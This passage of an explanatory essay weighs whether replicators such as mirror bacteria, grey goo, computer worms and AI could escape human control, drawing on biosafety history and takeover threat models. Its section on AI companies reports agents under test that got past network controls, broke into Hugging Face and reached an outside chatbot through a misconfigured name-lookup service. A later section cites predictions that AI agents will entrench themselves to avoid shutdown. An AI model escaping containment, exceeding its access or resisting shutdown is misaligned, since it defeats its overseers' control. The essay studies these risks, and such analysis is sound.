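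The rebuttal came from the Life Sciences Network, which *GE parties fight to finish* (Beston, 2001) described as an umbrella group of industry and scientists who supported genetic engineering. The rebuttal's strongest points are easy to check, though, and Ingham conceded the main ones. *Did you hear the story about the GMO* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2025), from a site that favours biotechnology, quotes her admission that she had been wrong about the field trials. She called the destruction of land plants "an extrapolation from the laboratory evidence" and one of several possible scenarios. The Green Party, which had called her as a witness, asked the commission to disregard the claim.

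Nobody has explained why the wheat died. Walter and colleagues suggested that the number of added bacteria might have killed it, but the plants survived when the same number of parent-strain bacteria were added to the soil. Ingham also made a reasonable complaint to the commission that the standard safety tests exposed ducks, fish and water fleas to a new organism but did not require testing it on plants.

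### Why mirror bacteria might be different

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. The two forms can behave very differently in the body. IFLScience's *Synthetically made mirror bacteria could pose a huge risk to multicellular life* gives the example of carvone, which smells of spearmint in one form and caraway in the other. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones, while mirror bacteria would build their proteins from right-handed parts and their DNA from left-handed ones.

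Mirror bacteria would not arise by chance. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* explains that evolution proceeds in small steps and could not flip all of an organism's molecules at once. The same obstacle applies to Drexler's gears, and a designer could get around it in both cases. The origin premise therefore holds as well for mirror bacteria as for nanomachines, and the argument has to rely on people being careful.

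In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make such bacteria. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the article. They worried mainly that, because immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, the defences of people, animals and plants might not respond properly to reversed ones. The bacteria might then multiply to very high levels in the body and cause something like septic shock, according to BroBible's *Scientists Want 'Mirror Life' Research Banned Because Of 'Unprecedented Risk' To Humans*.

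Mirror bacteria might also have few enemies outdoors. Viruses that infect bacteria need the cell's machinery to reproduce, and a mirror cell's machinery would be the mirror image of what they need. Microbes that eat bacteria might not be able to digest mirror ones. This lack of enemies could matter more than how fast mirror bacteria grow. Suppose that ordinary bacteria in a pond divide once a day and that predators and viruses kill them at the same rate, so b equals d and their number stays level. If nothing killed mirror bacteria and they had enough food, one cell would become nearly 100 billion in a year, even if they divided only once every ten days.

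A lack of food might stop mirror bacteria from spreading. Much of what bacteria eat also has a handedness, and mirror bacteria would have trouble using the ordinary forms. They could live on nutrients that have no handedness, but these are less common. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports the worry that they might spread anyway because they lack predators. Nobody knows how large a population these nutrients could support in natural soil or seawater.

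Scientists disagree about how far to restrict this kind of research. Ting Zhu, a biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image enzymes, defended research on mirror molecules in *Nature* in September 2025.

Existing drugs might help individual patients, since some antibiotics have no handedness and should work on either kind of cell, but nobody could treat wild animals and plants on a large scale. Mirror versions of proteins seem to last longer in the body and are less likely to provoke an immune response, according to BBC Science Focus. Drug designers value them for this, and it is also some evidence for what the 38 scientists fear. But a few injected molecules are very different from a multiplying germ that damages tissue, and the body may react to the damage even if it can't recognise the cause. The title of a 2026 *MIT Technology Review* article, *No one's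 sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, fairly describes the evidence.

### From a research grant to a funding ban

Scientists had long known about the danger. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop at the US National Academies, Smith (2025) recalled a 1992 letter to *Science*. Its writer pointed out that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life, and urged anyone who wanted to synthesise life to consider such matters "in detail before getting started".

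In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold ideas for the US National Science Foundation to fund, and mirror bacteria were one of their favourites. That year the foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million in total, to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). The appeal was partly scientific curiosity. Adamala told the New York Times that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" and that a mirror cell would amount to a second tree of life.

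Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies the risks of biotechnology, did much to change this. Zimmer (2024), in the same New York Times article, writes that Esvelt had vaguely wondered whether mirror cells might be dangerous, and took the question seriously once it began to look possible to make them. He took his concerns to biosecurity experts at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on threats such as pandemics. Several scientists who had been working towards mirror life looked at the risks, gave up the goal and signed the warning. They recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerged that the danger was not extraordinary. They say that no one is now trying to make them.

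This is some of the best evidence for the care premise. People who were able to do the work, and wanted to, examined the danger and stopped before an accident happened. They also distrusted the kind of built-in limit that had failed with Kerr's bees.

But they gave up little by stopping. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides that members of the group presented that April, puts mirror bacteria 10 to 30 years away and describes their practical benefit as limited. No one had a nearly finished product to abandon or a competitor about to overtake them. The call to stop also came more than 30 years after the letter in *Science*, and a government funded the work for part of that time. Scientists in another field might not have someone like Esvelt, or as much time.

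The call has had some effect on governments. More than 150 experts discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025, and further meetings followed in Manchester and at the National Academies that September. In March 2026, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, because laboratories had built several of the necessary parts. In July, as part of a wider policy on dangerous biology, the White House barred federal agencies from funding research on mirror life, although the government had funded work on mirror cells in 2019.

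Researchers who break the new US rules on risky pathogen research can lose their federal money and be barred from new grants for five years, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will confuse researchers about what is allowed. The policy covers only government-funded work, and Congress would have to pass a law to control privately funded research. No government had yet banned work on mirror life by law, and scientists disagree about whether it is too early to do so. A voluntary halt binds only the people who agree to it, and one laboratory that disagreed could be enough to defeat it. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the technical report, told AAI (2025), the news service of the American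 Association of Immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed".

If somebody did make mirror bacteria and lost control of them, people might struggle to respond. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise governments to start work now on laws, treaties and other measures that take time, and to treat countermeasures as a limited fallback. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (2026) reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life, which could help people notice an escape. Even with a reliable detector, people would need a way to kill bacteria that had already spread through soil and water.

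## Whether people would be careful enough

The scientists who gave up on mirror bacteria were following an example that biologists set half a century earlier. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. Other biologists asked Berg what would happen if the bacteria escaped and multiplied inside people, and he postponed the experiment.

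The care premise predicts this kind of behaviour from anyone able to make a dangerous replicator.

### The Asilomar meeting

In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking biologists everywhere to suspend two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different sources. According to *Trust in Science*, one kind would add genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria. The other would join self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer. No law required biologists to stop these experiments, but they seem to have done so.

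In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed on how to resume experiments with recombinant DNA. According to *CRISPR as agent*, a study of how scientists write about gene editing, the meeting's most significant result was four levels of physical containment for experiments of different risk. The published statement, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975), also recommended using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory, and advised against some experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this advice into rules for the researchers it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as most of the experiments began to look safer than people had feared.

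Nobody has since traced an epidemic to an escaped recombinant organism. The precautions may not be the reason, because the organisms might have been harmless anyway. But Asilomar is better evidence of restraint than the case of mirror bacteria, because the biologists at Asilomar had experiments ready to run, rivals who might run them first, and techniques that soon became the basis of an industry.

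Even then, some biologists thought safety precautions would hold back research too much. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale, who said at an earlier Asilomar meeting that precautions would slow the search for ways to control cancer, and that "it behooves us to accept some risk", even if five or ten people died.

The meeting also did not account for people who might use the new genetics to make weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained that threat to the others. The Soviet Union was by then starting a secret programme to make such weapons, and an agreement in California would not have stopped it.

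### AI companies hold back

AI companies faced a newer test of their caution in 2026, with far more money at stake. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, reports that after the break-in the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and added monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

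On 20 September a second model got out, but not as far. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that an agent in training found a badly configured name-lookup service and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the work after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

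During that pause, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting system. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that the company did not claim its isolated environments were impossible to breach.

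OpenAI halted training after escapes. Its main rival, Anthropic, also slowed down, though it says no incident forced it to. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that the company will wait 14 days before using each new leading model to help develop better ones.

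It is hard to say how much Amodei's company gave up through this restraint. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei was judging his own company's sacrifice, and Dave Karpf had already objected in September to letting the industry regulate itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) noted that Amodei was winning the race when he called for it to slow down.

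Amodei thinks that stopping altogether is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He expects care to work through limits and good practice, and compares the opposing view to the belief that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Amodei's view the "operational excellence" theory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build.

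### Accidents that need no fools

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that with some technologies, even excellent operators cannot prevent every accident. His main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

According to Perrow, the accident began when a little water leaked into the air lines that worked some of the plant's instruments, and the pumps that helped cool the reactor shut off. Backup pumps started, but maintenance workers had left their valves closed, and a repair tag hid one of the lights that would have shown this. A relief valve then opened, as it should have, but stuck open. Its indicator light showed only whether the valve had received the signal to close, so when the light went out, the operators believed the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show too much water in the system,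 so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted.

Nobody in this story did anything very stupid, and the plant could have survived any one of the faults. Perrow traced the disaster to two properties of the plant. Its parts affected each other in ways that nobody planned and operators couldn't see, which he called interactive complexity. It also had tight coupling, meaning each step followed the last too quickly for anyone to intervene. He thought these properties make conflicting demands on an organisation, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise, while tight coupling requires everyone to carry out a fixed drill at once. Extra safety devices may not help much either, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Xerox, for example, the feature that made the worm reliable also crashed the building's computers.

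A spreading replicator is about as tightly coupled as a system can be, because each copy starts the next whether or not people have had time to respond. Perrow put recombinant DNA in the same class as nuclear plants and wanted to restrict it. Forty years have passed without a disaster, which so far counts against his view of recombinant DNA.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, found organisations that seemed to be exceptions to Perrow's theory. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres are complex and tightly coupled, yet have very few accidents. Their staff train constantly, report their own mistakes, and let junior people stop an operation that looks wrong. But a carrier crew can learn from thousands of landings, while the first team to make a new kind of replicator would have had no such practice.

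### What escapes from laboratories

Microbiologists do have that practice, and they have counted some of their failures. Robert Pike and S. Edward Sulkin collected 4,079 infections caught in laboratories between 1930 and 1978, of which 168 were fatal. Fewer than one in five came from an accident that anyone had noticed. For the following two decades, A. Lynn Harding and Karen Brandt Byers found 1,267 infections and 22 deaths. For 2000 to 2021, Stuart Blacksell and colleagues found 309 infections with 51 different pathogens, eight deaths, and 16 escapes from laboratories (*The Lancet Microbe*, 2024).

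The reviews used different methods and could count only reported cases, so the great improvement these numbers appear to show may not be real. None of the reviews can give a rate, because nobody knows how many people worked with pathogens or for how long.

The escapes often have mundane causes. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease broke out among cattle near Pirbright in southern England. Investigators concluded that the virus had probably leaked from old drains on a site shared by a research institute and a vaccine company, and that lorries had then carried contaminated mud onto the roads. The site's users had known that the drains needed work and had been arguing over who should pay. In 2019 a vaccine factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant. Live *Brucella* bacteria escaped in the factory's exhaust gas and infected more than 10,000 people in the area.

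*Brucella* rarely passes from one person to another, so that outbreak ended by itself. Influenza passes easily between people. A strain that appeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950, which is very hard to explain if it had been circulating and mutating in the meantime. Most virologists who have studied it think people brought it back, through either a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial that went wrong. It spread around the world, and its descendants infected people for more than 30 years.

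Sceptics can point out how rarely this happens. American laboratories that work with the most dangerous pathogens reported 639 possible releases between 2004 and 2010, according to a review by government scientists. These led to 11 infections and no known spread to anyone else. Several barriers usually stood between a spill and an outbreak. But anyone who argues that capable people would be careful enough has to show that they would take enough care with the drains as well as the experiment.

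### Castle Bravo

Experts can also follow every procedure and still be wrong about what they are making. On 1 March 1954, American scientists exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. They expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million.

The error was in the chemistry of the fuel, or rather in its nuclear physics. Part of the fuel was lithium, which comes in two natural forms. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the atom splits into helium and tritium, and the tritium then takes part in fusion:

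⁶Li + n → ⁴He + ³H.

Only about 40% of the lithium in the bomb was of this kind. The rest was lithium-7, and the designers assumed that it would contribute almost nothing. But a hydrogen bomb produces very fast neutrons, and these can split lithium-7 as well:

⁷Li + n → ⁴He + ³H + n.

This reaction also makes tritium, and it leaves a neutron that can cause further reactions, so most of the material the designers had assumed was inert acted as fuel.

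Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands, whose people had to leave, and on a Japanese fishing boat well outside the area the Americans had declared dangerous. One of the boat's crew died later that year. The bomb's designers were among the best physicists in the world, and they had good reason to predict the yield correctly, since some of their colleagues were in a bunker on the same atoll.

Nuclear physicists had earlier calculated, correctly, that the first atomic test would not set fire to the atmosphere. The philosopher Toby Ord compares the two cases in *The Precipice* (2020). He thinks such calculations are too unreliable to stake humanity's future on, though he doesn't conclude that they are wrong half the time.

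### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

Ord had worked out the general problem ten years before, with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They were writing about fears that a particle accelerator might destroy the Earth, but their formula applies to any claim that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Let X be the disaster and A the event that the argument for safety is sound. Then

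P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

When an expert says the chance of disaster is one in a billion, that is the chance if the expert's argument is sound. The public wants to know the overall chance of disaster, which also takes into account the possibility that the argument is flawed.

Suppose that engineers calculate a one-in-a-billion chance that a replicator will survive outdoors. Suppose that one such argument in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and that when it does, the replicator has a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving. Then

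P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure that the engineers reported, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If they refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the true risk would hardly change.

Adding a second argument helps much more than making the first more precise. If the second fails as rarely as the first, and for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong only one time in a million, and the total risk falls to about two in a billion. But two arguments that share an assumption can fail together. However many teams had recalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, all of them would have been wrong if they had treated lithium-7 as inert.

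The formula is hard to apply because nobody knows P(X|not A). A bad argument can still have a true conclusion. Robert Freitas's estimate of how long grey goo would take to consume the biosphere, for example, contained two errors that cancelled out. And if there were strong independent reasons to think that a replicator couldn't survive outdoors, a mistake in one proof of this wouldn't be cause for alarm. Natural history provides such reasons for ordinary microbes, which have competed with each other for billions of years, but fewer for mirror bacteria, which no living thing has ever encountered.

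OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should ideally make a structured safety argument from evidence before they continue a major training run, as people do in aviation and nuclear power. The company treats this as a goal and doesn't think such arguments can yet be as rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

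### When one person is enough

The premise that people would be careful enough has to hold for many groups, because the least careful one may be enough to release a runaway replicator. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who admires Pinker, raised this objection in his 2018 *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now*. He wrote that anyone who trusts programmers not to build a destructive AI has to explain why people built nuclear weapons, and did so for reasons that seemed morally impeccable to them. He added that the code of a dangerous AI would be much easier to copy than a bomb, and that "it would only take one."

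Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg gave this problem a name and some mathematics in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Imagine that each of N people could release a replicator without anyone else's help, and that releasing it would in fact do more harm than good. All of them mean well. Each estimates the benefits and harms, makes some error, and goes ahead only if the benefits look larger. If each has a chance p of wrongly deciding to go ahead, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

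1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 1%, this is about 10% for ten people, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,000. Even if the average person in the group is very careful, it makes little difference, because the most optimistic person effectively makes the decision.

Some people can release a replicator even if others are careful, as happened in New Zealand. After a virus that kills rabbits escaped in Australia, New Zealand farmers wanted it too, but in July 1997 their government considered the evidence and refused. Within weeks the virus was killing rabbits in the South Island. Some farmers had smuggled it in, mixed the organs of infected rabbits in kitchen blenders, and spread the mixture over their land, although many others had presumably obeyed the decision.

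The figure of 63% assumes that people err independently, but real people talk to each other. If all 100 rely on one report, and err only when the report is wrong, the chance that anybody acts is 1%. If they form ten groups that share information only internally, the chance is about 10%. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend this kind of sharing, and suggest that someone should usually defer to the others if most of them oppose acting. Asilomar worked in much this way. There were few relevant laboratories, their leaders knew each other, and many of them relied on the same funder.

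One drawback of sharing information is that nobody is left to disagree if the common report is wrong. People's decisions can also influence each other in a way that raises the risk, because a person who expects a rival to go ahead anyway has less reason to hold back. If that expectation raised each person's chance of acting, p, from 1% to 5%, the chance that at least one of 100 people would act would rise from 63% to over 99%. Amodei gives a version of this reason for not stopping AI development. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), also included a warning that commercial incentives could spur "a race to the bottom".

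How much the unilateralist's curse matters depends on how many people can act alone. Thousands of people can write a worm, but very few could make a mirror bacterium in the next decade, and a self-replicating nanomachine might need a national programme. For now, it could be enough for a handful of people to be careful with those last two, but the number of people who can act alone tends to grow as tools get cheaper.

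### The projects that Pinker didn't know about

It seems hard to predict what capable people will decline to build. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), for example, Pinker wrote that he knew of no projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. He thought AGI would be commercially dubious and the concept was barely coherent.

Pinker was wrong about the projects even then. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute had published a survey the previous November that counted 45 of them in 30 countries. DeepMind and OpenAI were among the largest. Two months after Pinker's book came out, OpenAI published a charter saying it would try to build AGI directly.

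Companies now say openly that they want to build AGI. OpenAI describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" within a year or two if current trends continue. Investors evidently don't find the idea commercially dubious. Pinker could still say that AGI is a muddled concept, and the companies do define it in different ways, but they are trying to build it anyway.

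None of this means AI developers are stupid, and they know about the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for "extreme caution", and OpenAI says it will push for international ways to decide when development should slow or stop. Pinker's advice about the Doomsday Computer was not to build one. Developers who think they might be building something like it have chosen to continue, carefully, because they see great benefits and expect others to build it if they don't.

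### Learning from small failures

Sceptics can answer most of this well by arguing that people don't have to be careful enough at the start, because technologies fail in small ways first and people learn from each failure. Tests catch some faults, and lawsuits make companies pay for others. Worms became rarer after 2004 because Microsoft and its customers had learned from the earlier ones.

The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", according to 日本時事新聞. By September its monitors could catch, within 15 minutes, an agent that had reached the internet, and the company then built a faster way to stop one. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed cases in which their models had reached real organisations during tests.

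Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun in 2019, doubts that anyone can take such learning for granted. When Pinker appealed to the "culture of safety" in advanced societies, Russell answered in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* that the same culture had produced Chernobyl and Fukushima. He added that a working culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things might fail, which Pinker wanted the worriers to stop doing.

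Liability gives companies a reason to be careful. EconoTimes reported that California sued OpenAI in November over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped from test environments, and asked a court to order safeguards. But a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm to other people is $10 billion, while the company's own expected loss is at most $100 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than $100 million on prevention, even though spending up to $10 billion would be worthwhile. Amodei doesn't think liability alone can ensure safety, so he wants to keep it and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

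People can also draw the wrong lesson from small failures. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after several flights, all of which had returned safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how managers and engineers gradually came to see the damage as an acceptable risk.

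With replicators this mistake would be especially easy to make. Suppose that each copy produces R further copies, on average, before it stops working. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts from one copy will reach an average total of

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

When R is 0.5, the total is two copies. When R is 0.95, it is 20, which is still a very small accident. An improvement of only 10% would then raise R to 1.045, and only a shortage of whatever the replicator lives on would limit the outbreak. Because accidents stay small until R passes 1, people who judged the danger by past damage would get almost no warning. Even just above 1, most escapes of a single copy would probably die out by chance, and each failure would look like proof that the replicator couldn't spread.

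People could learn from such accidents if they measured R itself. They would have to notice an escape, recognise it as one, and count the copies, but most of the infections in Pike and Sulkin's collection had no known cause. People could also keep early failures small. A replicator that needs an ingredient found only in the laboratory will stop copying itself when the ingredient runs out, which is why the Asilomar biologists asked for weakened bacteria. Its makers could then observe many failures before anyone tried a hardier version.

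Where nobody arranges this, the outcome depends on what limits the replicator meets outside. Slammer ran out of vulnerable machines, and their owners could restart and patch them, so people were able to learn from even the worst computer worms. Cold winters limited the spread of African bees. An early escape of grey goo that ate only tyre rubber would be expensive, but people would learn a lot from it. A mirror bacterium that could live in ordinary soil, with nothing to eat it, might give people no small failures to learn from, because the first escape that anyone noticed could already be too widespread to reverse.

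## Whether spreading everywhere amounts to taking over

According to the control premise, even a replicator that nobody could remove would not have taken over the world. Cyanobacteria, for example, spread through the oceans and changed the planet's air without governing anything.

People who ask whether a replicator could take over may have any of four outcomes in mind. It could spread to almost everywhere its copies can survive. It could do damage from which people recover. It could destroy humanity, either by killing everyone or by leaving survivors who can never rebuild. Or it could gain lasting control over what happens in the world. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly distinguish extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Disempowered people might survive and even prosper, but they could never regain a say in civilisation's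 future.

Something can have a large effect on the world without controlling it. A heater with a thermostat controls a room's temperature because, if someone opens a window, it works harder and keeps the room near the chosen temperature. A fire changes the temperature far more but doesn't hold it at any particular level. A replicator would control the world only if it could keep events on some course even when people tried to change it.

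People can also lose control without anything else gaining it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) sorted 12 imagined cases of people losing control of AI by how severe the harm would be and how hard it would be to stop. Their worst category covers human extinction. Neither scale measures whether anything is in charge afterwards, so an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would still belong in that category.

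### Four hard cases

| Case | Outcome | Who or what decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| A worm that is on every computer and does nothing | Presence everywhere | The computers' owners, and anyone who can send the worm instructions |
| A worm that wipes every computer | Presence, then severe damage | The people who rebuild |
| Grey goo that eats the biosphere | Destruction of humanity | Nobody |
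| A program that runs essential services people dare not switch off | Possibly control, without any spread | People, if they can still replace it; otherwise the program |

The closest real example of the idle worm is Conficker, which infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008 and did little with them. Every day, each copy of the early versions generated a list of 250 web addresses and checked them for instructions. Security researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses so that the worm's makers couldn't use them. Whoever held those addresses could have controlled millions of computers, even though the worm controlled nothing on its own.

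A worm that wiped every computer would also erase itself. People would have to rebuild in terrible conditions, and many might die before anyone restored supplies of food, water and medicine. But about 2.5 billion people lived with almost no computers in 1950, so humanity would very probably survive. Backups that were offline would survive too, as Maersk's server in Ghana did. If the worm spared one country's computers, that country's government might gain enormous power over the others, which could amount to a takeover by people.

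Grey goo that ate the biosphere would leave nobody to rebuild, and it would then run out of food and stop. If it could also live on sunlight, it might cover the planet for millions of years, but it would not steer events any more than cyanobacteria do.

It is hardest to say whether a program has taken over when people dare not switch it off. In the late 1990s, many old programs stored years as two digits and were likely to fail in 2000. Banks and governments couldn't do without them, so people spent an estimated $300 billion or more on repairs. The programs limited people's options, but they didn't resist repair, and people stayed in charge.

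An AI that could resist would be different. In a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, predicts that savvy agents will deliberately "enmesh themselves in essential functions" such as power grids and finance, which would make them harder to switch off. The same document quotes a scenario in which losing access to an AI feels to its users like losing both a laptop and a best friend. Sienicki and Sienicki don't count such reliance as permanent disempowerment while people can still overrule the AI, replace it or change the arrangement. If people lost all of those options, the AI would have lasting control, even if it ran in a single building and had never copied itself.

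### Whether grey goo would need intelligence

Some people argue that goo could overrun the world only if it were intelligent, so the fear of grey goo is really a fear of AI. A machine with fixed behaviour responds to every attack in the same way, so anything that destroys one copy should destroy the rest. People would also defend the resources the goo needed, perhaps with self-copying machines of their own, and the goo would have to outwit them to win. If they are right, the measures that keep AI safe would also protect against replicators, and nanotechnology would need no separate safeguards.

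A thermostat needs no intelligence to control a room's temperature, but its owner can defeat it by unplugging it. Anything that controlled the world would have to cope with billions of people trying things it had never encountered.

The argument is much weaker when applied to destruction, because people need time to find a remedy and apply it everywhere. The smallpox virus changed very little, and Edward Jenner demonstrated a vaccine against it in 1796, yet people did not eradicate it until the late 1970s. It killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century alone. A fast replicator would leave people far less time to develop and distribute a remedy.

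Living replicators can also adapt without intelligence. By 1948, only a few years after penicillin came into wide use, more than half of the staphylococcus samples that Mary Barber tested at a London hospital were resistant to it. But evolution can't plan ahead, so it adapts replicators only to threats that have already killed some of them. If goo were designed so that any copying error broke it, it couldn't adapt at all, and a weapon that worked against it in one place would probably work in the next.

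A mindless replicator doesn't look for survivors either. A plague that spreads from person to person can miss a remote island or a sealed shelter. But goo that ate every plant would eventually starve even the people in a shelter it never reached.

People killed by grey goo would be just as dead as if a brilliant machine had killed them. Goo can't rule the world, so "takeover" is the wrong word for what it would do, but that is no reason to fear it less.

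### What software needs from people

Software can't repair a power line. It needs electricity, working computers and usually a network, and people provide all three. A worm that ruins its hosts therefore ends itself, but it may ruin a great many first. If each copy infects c new machines an hour, and its own host lasts D hours, then early in the outbreak each copy produces

R = c × D

new copies. A worm that infects six machines an hour and wipes each host after an hour leaves six successors for every copy that disappears, so it keeps growing until few vulnerable machines remain. It would die out early only if R were below 1. Needing its hosts prevents a destructive worm from lasting, but doesn't prevent the destruction.

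Today, an AI that could plan would have a reason not to kill everyone, because it would soon stop running without them. AI Impacts, a research group, makes this point in reply to Yudkowsky, who has compared losing to a superhuman AI with everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. Power stations need staff and spare parts. The chips that run AI last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, which relies on skills that engineers pass on through apprenticeship. An AI could practise this work first, but people would notice an AI making its own chips much more easily than one lying about its aims.

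The threat of breaking down can deter only something that foresees the breakdown and wants to avoid it. A computer worm can't foresee anything, so people can't use its dependence on them to bargain with it.

People disagree about how long AI will go on needing humans. Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep making copies of itself if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to mine quartz, make chips, and build and maintain power plants, and would have to find new materials as the old ones ran out. She thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years.

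The journalist Timothy B. Lee and Cotra debated this question in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* Lee's median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance within 20 years at under 10%. He said that robots' hands are still far cruder than human ones, and that a robot whose elbow motor wears out in a week is not worth owning. He also thought it might take decades to restart the world's chip factories if all their workers vanished and left only the machines and textbooks. Cotra answered that robots mostly need better brains, and that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on exactly the jobs that hold up chip production.

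Lee and Cotra disagreed less about the stage before robots could replace people, which matters more for control. Lee accepted that, a decade or more before then, an AI might run a whole society through people who wore cameras and earpieces and followed its instructions. He hoped nobody would put up with this and thought it would take tens of millions of workers. Cotra suggested that thousands might be enough. Either way, an AI could control the world while still depending on people, as every human ruler has.

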